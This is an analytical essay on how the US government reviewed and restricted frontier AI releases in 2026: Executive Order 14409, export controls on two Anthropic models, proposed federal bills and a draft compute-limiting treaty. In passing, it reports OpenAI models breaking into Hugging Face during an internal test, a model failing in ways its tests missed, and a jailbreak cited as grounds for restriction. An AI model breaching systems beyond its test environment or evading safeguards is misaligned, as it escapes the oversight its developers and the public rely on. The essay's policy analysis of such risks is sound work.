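Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, a 90-day review would use up about three-quarters of a leading developer's head start, and a 30-day review about a quarter.

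### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to any "covered frontier model". Officials develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it, and a model above the threshold is covered. Outsiders cannot apply this definition because the benchmark is classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is covered after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

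The benchmark deals only with cyberattack and defence. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or banks. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public launch, and most defenders have to wait for the review to finish.

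The order leaves the rules for using the model during those 30 days to a separate framework, which had to cover confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Officials would presumably test how the model could help attackers and defenders. The order gives them no power to extend the review or refuse a release, and under one clause it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under another, it creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a slow review in court.

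### Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited national security. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, explains that the order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls normally restrict what leaves a country, but American law can also treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls on frontier models.

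Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. On 26 June the government let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). The private negotiations took eighteen days.

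The government did not disclose its concern at first. The senators' letter says it was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, another private organisation had raised the problem, and the government gave its justification verbally, without an expert report. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials beforehand and received assurances that it was safe. Fable returned with tighter safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models.

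If a jailbreak was the reason, nationality was a poor basis for the restriction. American criminals could use the same jailbreak as foreign criminals, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic might be the person best placed to fix it. The Commerce Department seems to have chosen export controls because it already had the authority to impose them. The controls stopped access quickly, which mattered a lot if officials had good evidence of a serious danger. But nobody outside the negotiations can tell how strong the evidence was or which change persuaded officials to relent.

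### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Instead it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news". On 8 July the administration gave the company what Axios called "the green light" for a broad launch. All three quotations appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

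The delay lasted twelve days. No law required OpenAI to wait, and the review framework did not yet exist. The table compares the order's text with what happened to the two companies that summer.

| Part | Text of Executive Order 14409 | Practice in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | Officials' concern about a particular model |
| Evidence | Classified tests | An undisclosed security finding for Fable and Mythos; a preview of GPT-5.6 |
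| Decider | The developer | The Commerce Department for Fable and Mythos; OpenAI, at the government's request, for GPT-5.6 |
| Default | Release goes ahead as planned | Access stays limited until officials are satisfied |
| Sanction | None | Export controls, already used against Anthropic |
| Exit | None needed, since the order restricts nothing | Private negotiation |

### A framework that few people have read

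The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the order's 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official defended the decision not to publish the framework, saying the administration did not have to share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified. The official added that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

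Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August. By their account, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model.

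The White House also told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). That makes the results more accurate, because late training can change what a model does. But the review then comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an internal test. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the framework still had no procedure for companies to report such incidents publicly. One source summarised the framework's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean", which suggests that the definition is vague.

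Keeping the framework secret favours the companies that attended the meetings, because small developers cannot prepare for a review whose rules they have not seen. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

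There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them. But the government can publish a threshold without publishing its tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long stated the key length at which an encryption product becomes subject to controls. For AI, she suggests a public measure of computing power or capability as a first screen, followed by secret tests. Computing power alone would be a poor definition of danger because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount.

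The secrecy also makes it hard to know how officials handled the models released in the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and both seem to be the kind of model the order was meant to cover. A launch without a visible delay could mean that the model passed the review, that its developer declined a review, or that the NSA did not designate the model. Customers cannot tell which unless the company or an official discloses it.

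CAISI might have given the public some of this information, but it had meanwhile become less independent. De Mooy writes that a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. Former officials told reporters that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

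Some people told AP that a closer link to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. It may, but staff who answer to the White House will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses it. Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, which could be a second source of advice.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which has no legal force. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls, and as a sign that the government would leave the companies to regulate themselves.

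It had no firm timetable either until 3 December, when members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls them official deadlines for a "nonbinding accord". CNA gives the details:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
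| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models from reaching systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These steps address a danger that the June order did not, because they apply to what models do inside a company as well as to what customers can do with them. The deadlines also let outsiders check whether a company has acted. But none of the reported terms requires a company to wait for an audit before releasing a model. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model the next day and remain in compliance. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and the announced terms set no penalty for missing a deadline.

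### Whether this is licensing

A licensing system makes an act illegal without official permission. Executive Order 14409 does not do this, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as stopping short of a licence. The Service's analysts worry more that the order may be too weak than that it may be too strict, because a major developer could decline to take part or 30 days could be too short to find the risks.

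The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has acquired the powers of a licensing agency because it can decide what standard a model must meet, who gets the model early and when the public can have it. The think tank sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer and thinks OpenAI heeded it two weeks later. It also warns that an administration that chooses trusted partners in secret could give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other.

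The Cato Institute reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction. It dislikes the FDA's approval process and would not copy it for AI, but it considers the informal system in some ways worse than a formal licence, because an agency that works under a statute has to decide on technical grounds, publish reasons and hear appeals. Cato found almost none of this in the treatment of Fable.

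Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration on 4 August. They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, and they supported "serious, technically informed action" against misuse. But they complained that nobody knew the standards or legal basis for restricting a model, and they feared that businesses would move to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without warning. The Center for American Progress and Cato also want Congress to replace the present practice with a law.

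Before Trump signed the order, Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, argued against any approval requirement. He considers AI models closer to software or speech than to drugs, and American law rarely requires permission to publish. He also says approval would be slow, citing safety reviews of new aircraft that take five to nine years, and that foreign developers would keep releasing models in the meantime. He would rather give CAISI more money and fix the insecure software that makes AI hacking dangerous.

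The comparison with aircraft is a weak objection to a review that lasts at most 30 days. The comparison with speech is also incomplete, because a hosted model can carry out an attack as well as explain one. Castro's warning about politics has held up better. He wrote that once a release needs permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones", citing Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as an example. Weeks later another department shut down Anthropic's best models. The Center for American Progress concedes that the shutdown may have been legitimate, but without published reasons the company's customers could not rule out retaliation.

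The administration defends the order by citing its text, which makes participation voluntary, disclaims licensing, and rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening section. This defence is accurate about the order but does not address the critics' point about export controls, which the administration can impose whether or not a developer has volunteered for review.

For Anthropic and OpenAI, the practice in June and July worked much like licensing. One company needed the government's agreement to restore its models, and the other waited for clearance before a broad launch. But two cases in a month do not establish a permanent system, and OpenAI's public statement described a request and did not mention a threat. If later developers released covered models against officials' wishes without consequences, the critics would be wrong about the system as a whole, but the secrecy prevents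 outsiders from checking whether this has happened.

### What the government could still undo

The Fable order worked within hours because the model was on servers that Anthropic controlled. The same order could not have recalled published weights. Hosting also made the order reversible. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic could switch the models back on, and the loss was mainly eighteen days of use.

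That loss was still considerable for customers who had built products on the models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. De Mooy points out that universities, hospitals and banks now have to plan for the possibility that the government could cut off a supplier without notice.

De Mooy proposes that reviews have a fixed maximum length, after which release follows automatically unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give reasons. This is a sensible default for a hosted model, since the government can still intervene if a problem appears later. But a developer planning to release open weights should wait if the review is late or inconclusive.

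The reported framework exempts open weights from review. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. One is the familiar objection that users can remove the safeguards. The other is that the administration wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said he wants the whole world to prefer American open models.

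The objection about safeguards is weak here because CAISI already tests models without them. Competing with China is a real economic interest, but it does not make a dangerous model safer to publish. A better argument is that a voluntary American process could never have reached the Chinese developers of the strongest open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. American developers could still have taken part, and Fortune reported that some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

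## Laws and bills that would let a government refuse a release

The US Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, although Congress had not designed those controls for reviewing AI models. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that a legal technology company sued over the order and that members of both parties questioned its legal basis. The department later withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reconsider. By December, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would give officials explicit power to stop a dangerous model and let developers contest the decision.

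### What the law already allows

The European Union already has the power to refuse a release, but its AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, and must assess and reduce the risks.

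Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require developers to reduce serious risks. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

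A release therefore goes ahead by default. This works fairly well for hosted models but poorly for published weights. The two-week notice helps because a developer usually passes the threshold well before release, but the Commission would still have to act on it in time.

In mainland China, a company generally has to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering a generative AI service to the public. A technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The review therefore concentrates on what a service tells its users. It does not cover models that a company uses only internally, so it offers little protection against theft or accidents during development.

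American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* explains that Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits of whether companies follow their own policies. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits it.

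KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes a proposal by State Senator Josh Becker to make major developers devote a set share of their research spending to safety, publish the figures and have them independently verified. This could fund better safeguards, but a company could meet the spending target and still release a dangerous model.

### The FRONTIER Act

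In July 2026 U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, the first of the main federal bills. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department.

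The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", but developers would not need approval for a release. A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or evading control.

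According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary finding, then a 90-day final order based on a written finding. Renewing the final order would require a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

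Under the bill, this would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Anthropic on those grounds, though it might have given a different reason.

The bill treats publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new risk report but would not need permission. Another weakness is that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the law to a smaller model with dangerous skills.

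The July text would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws made it worse than nothing. Trahan revised the bill in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build other models. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

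### Three other designs

Anthropic's draft bill, which *Politico* published in October after a leak, would have a judge decide whether to block a model's release. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case against the model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public.

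Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. Hashim considers the draft's rules on company security, escapes from containment and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part that overrides state law.

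Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties.

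| Part | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for refusal | Imminent catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Unacceptable danger | No approval yet |
| Evidence | Assessments by licensed private verifiers | The department's own case to the court | Tests by government staff | Assessments by private verifiers |
| Decider | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge | Commerce Secretary | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
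| Who has to make the case | The Secretary | The department | The developer on the standards, the Secretary on a block | The developer |
| If no one decides | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead if the model meets the standards | Release waits |
| Legal challenge | Hearing, then the Washington courts | The case starts in court | Court review under general law, unless the act changes it | Court review under general law, unless the act changes it |

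In June, OpenAI published its own blueprint, which relied on CAISI and on private assessors, most of whom did not yet exist. In September, opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have given the government 45 days' access to new models. A right to examine a model does not by itself let the government refuse its release, but it would give officials evidence for using some other power.

An older Senate bill came closer to licensing. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a testing programme in the Department of Energy and a ban on selling advanced systems until they met the programme's safety criteria. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a much broader plan, in which every AI company would need a federal charter. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*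 (2026) notes that Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would also need approval before release.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident, but it would do little before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that a company offering a system to others would be covered only if it had earned at least $500 million from that system the year before, which rules out a new model. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but that attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

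### One model under three bills

Suppose one of the largest developers trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to publish the weights in a month. Tests suggest that the model could help a skilled biologist make a virus spread more easily. The company's experts think there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will use the model to kill more than 50 people. Outside experts put the chance at 20 per cent, and neither group can show that the other is wrong.

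Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish a report on the risks, and its private verifier would judge whether the model's benefits outweighed them. If the verifier was worried but did not consider the risk imminent, the developer could publish the weights on schedule. If the verifier considered the risk imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary, who could block the release for 45 days and then for another 90. After those 135 days, the Secretary would need a new finding to keep blocking it. If the experts still disagreed by then, the order might lapse and the developer could publish the weights.

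Much would depend on how a judge read "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that definition covers the model as soon as publication is near, because the risk would then exist even if an attack were years away. But a judge who gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning might want evidence that an attack was coming soon.

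The Secretary's burden would also depend on what had to be proved. In hearings, American agencies usually have to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. If the claim were that an attack will happen, even a 20 per cent chance would fall well short. But the bill concerns a foreseeable and material risk, and the Secretary could plausibly show that such a risk probably existed. Requiring proof of the risk seems right when the danger is a small chance of a very large loss.

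The MONITOR Act would probably stop the same model, because a regulator who could not tell which estimate was right would have reason to withhold approval. The developer would then have to offer something safer, such as hosted access, or produce better evidence, for example by testing a deliberately altered copy, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss. But some disagreements about biology may never be settled, so the Act could delay a useful model for years.

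Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would examine the model before the developer's own staff began to use it, so they could find the problem before a thief had much chance to steal the weights. The outcome would then depend on standards that officials had not yet written. The model would fail a standard that required developers to show that their models gave no serious help with pandemic viruses, but it might pass one that only required certain tests, unless the Secretary intervened.

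Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately but that most other parts of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, says the emergency power is for "a serious and immediate danger". A model whose risk is uncertain might not qualify, so its developer could probably publish the weights during those 18 months.

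For published weights, the MONITOR Act has the better default. The FRONTIER Act is easier to defend for hosted models.

### Free speech

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, government orders that stop people from publishing something. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A developer could argue that a ban on publishing weights is also a prior restraint.

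The government could cite a 1979 case in which a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. He thought wrongly silencing the magazine would be serious, but wrongly allowing publication might help spread nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. The ruling supports treating irreversible publication differently, but the way the case ended shows a ban achieves little once someone else has released the same thing.

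Two appeals courts later held that computer source code can be protected speech. One withdrew its opinion, and the other accepted that the government has more room to regulate code because code also makes computers do things. The argument for protection is weaker for weights, since programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas and nobody can read billions of weights that way. It is weaker still for a hosted model that carries out tasks. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, so Congress would be wise to write a law that could survive either ruling.

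Such a law would judge models by what they can do, such as help to make a weapon, not by the opinions they express. It would also need quick decisions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must promptly go to court and prove that the ban is justified. If judges applied this rule to model weights, the MONITOR Act would need a short deadline and a fast route to court. The FRONTIER Act might also need changing, because it leaves the developer to start the challenge. Anthropic's draft would fit the rule best, because the government would have to go to court first.

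### Fair procedure and the limits of agency power

The Constitution's guarantee of due process normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something valuable. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for acting. In an emergency, officials can act first and hold a hearing soon afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1981 for inspectors who shut down dangerous surface mines, and the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders work similarly.

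Secret evidence is hard to reconcile with a fair hearing. Officials may have good reasons to hide the details of a biological test, but a developer can't answer a finding it has not seen. One solution is to show the evidence to the developer's lawyers and scientists who have security clearances, and to publish a summary that leaves out the dangerous details.

Agencies also need authority from Congress. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency must point to clear authorisation before claiming power over a question of great economic and political importance. Two years later it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. An agency that based an AI licensing system on export controls would therefore take a large legal risk, and a new statute would be much safer.

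Even with a statute, an agency would have to explain its decisions and respond to the main evidence against them. NIH lost in court over the ice-minus bacteria because it had not done so. Judges usually defer to an agency's technical findings if the evidence reasonably supports them, but Anthropic's draft would end that deference. In the example above, a judge would have to choose between the 1 per cent and 20 per cent figures before the model's weights were released, without deferring to the government's biologists.

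Courts are also better at correcting wrongful refusals than wrongful releases. A developer has a strong reason to sue when officials block its model. If the Secretary received a warning and did nothing, outsiders would probably have no case, because American judges rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Under licensing, an injured party may be able to challenge a release because the approval is a formal decision. The FRONTIER Act could reduce the problem by requiring the Secretary to give written reasons for not acting on a verifier's warning.

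### Slow reviews and automatic approval

An understaffed licensing agency would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the gate in OpenAI's blueprint would be only as effective as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. It suggests that the government could assess models itself, because there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry that would have to start from nothing. CAISI's current budget would not cover much of this work.

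Some laws approve an application automatically if reviewers miss a deadline. From 1976 an American company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency intervened. Congress changed this in 2016 because too many chemicals had reached the market without a proper assessment. The EPA now has to reach a decision first, and its reviews have often taken much longer than 90 days. Neither rule made up for a shortage of reviewers. When reviews ran late, the old rule left the public at risk from chemicals that hadn't been properly assessed, while the new one makes companies wait.

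Automatic approval suits hosted models better than published weights. For weights, Congress could instead let the agency extend its review once, with published reasons, and then require it to approve the release, refuse it or take the case to court.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order restricting a model ends automatically unless the Secretary renews it, so officials can't keep a model off the market by failing to act. This protects well against arbitrary power when the model is hosted. But when the developer wants to release the weights, an overworked department could allow an irreversible release by missing a renewal date.

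### Capture, politics and incumbents

Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Verifiers that developers hire and pay have a reason to be lenient. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

The FRONTIER Act has stronger protections. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and GAO, the congressional watchdog, would report on their independence each year. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to warn early. But developers would still choose which verifier to hire. Letting the department assign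 verifiers would be safer.

The SAFE AI Act avoids the payment problem by using government evaluators. Evaluators who work inside a company for months may still start to see its problems as their own or hope for a job there. Rotating them and restricting which jobs they can take next would help, but strict limits could make it harder to recruit experts whom the companies can pay far more.

The risk of political bias is greatest where the Commerce Secretary decides, because the president appoints and can dismiss the Secretary. An administration might block a critic's model or let a supporter's through. Public criteria and written reasons make both easier to notice. The FRONTIER Act would also send every order to Congress. Requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic proposes, protects better against an unfair block, but it doesn't help when officials choose not to file a case. Hashim sees Anthropic's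 draft as an attempt to protect itself after the government had targeted it.

Any approval system also favours large companies somewhat, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over more customers. The FRONTIER Act limits this advantage by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest developers. But a small company can also publish a dangerous model, which is a weakness of exemptions based on revenue. It would make more sense to base the duty to be tested on what a model can do, and to have the government pay for small developers' tests.

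### The prospects in Congress

Democrats won control of both houses in November, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. They will need four more votes to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that can stop most bills there. Overriding a presidential veto would be harder because it takes two-thirds of each house. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves.

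The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three main bills with a sponsor from each party in early December, and its drafters were still asking experts for comments. If Congress passed it in January 2027 and Trump signed it at once, most of its rules would take effect in summer 2028.

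## Conditions for training more powerful AI

Most of the bills before Congress would apply to finished models, although the SAFE AI Act would have officials test a model before the developer's own staff used it. Other proposals would require a check even earlier, before the developer trains the model.

### Why the gate might come before training

A finished model can do harm before release if thieves steal it or staff use it, as the companies' own policies state. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways the company's tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before it let some staff use the model again. The break-in at Hugging Face that July also began inside the company, during a test.

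AI that automates AI research could leave too little time for a later review. If research ran ten times faster, developers could make about ten months' worth of progress at today's rate during a 30-day review. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues add that once such AI exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models. That would require much more intrusive inspections. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

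The drawback of an early gate is that there is no model to test yet. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do, so they would limit the computation used in training instead. A developer could also pause training at intervals to test the unfinished model, though by then the model might already be worth stealing.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

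In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence appeal for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that the development would be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Frank Wilczek, who had helped review the Brookhaven collider.

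Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that the restriction could be lifted, but the statement does not specify who would judge whether the measures are adequate.

The consensus condition requires experts to believe both that superintelligence could be built safely and that the actual developers would use the safe method. Surveys could measure these beliefs. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. There was clearly no consensus on safety then. Later results could be harder to judge. If 95 per cent of experts put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent, some people would call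 that consensus, but others would say that a risk just under 1 per cent was still far too high.

Polls, referendums or votes in a legislature could all show public support. In the institute's US poll, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The other 95 per cent may include people who want rapid progress under rules or have no opinion, so the poll does not justify the conclusion by the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll also covered only Americans, although a failure would affect everyone. Legislatures are probably the best judges of public support, because they can debate a specific proposal and be held accountable for the result.

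### A draft treaty with limits on computation

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, shows what a prohibition might look like as a treaty. It sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
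| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical or self-driving systems |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's. Training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal under the ban. People could keep using existing models, 50 to 100 of which were above the limit in mid-2025. Nobody could recall the models whose weights had been published.

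Governments would enforce the limits by tracking processors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily but might struggle to find clusters smaller than 100. At the same speed, a hidden cluster of 100 chips could reach the banned level in about four months. It would need 32 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so with present methods it could not train a model near the frontier.

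Better methods would change this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To hold ability constant, the limit after *n* years would have to be:

*L*(*n*) = 10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

After four years, the ban would have to start at about 1.2 × 10²² operations, close to the level at which the draft now begins to require approval. By then, the hidden cluster could train a model that matches a present 10²⁶-operation model in about five months. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. It acknowledges that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but without the restriction its limits on computation would soon stop working.

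### Who could change the limits

A Coalition Technical Body would run the system under an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. The council would appoint the body's director-general, and either government could veto the body's decisions.

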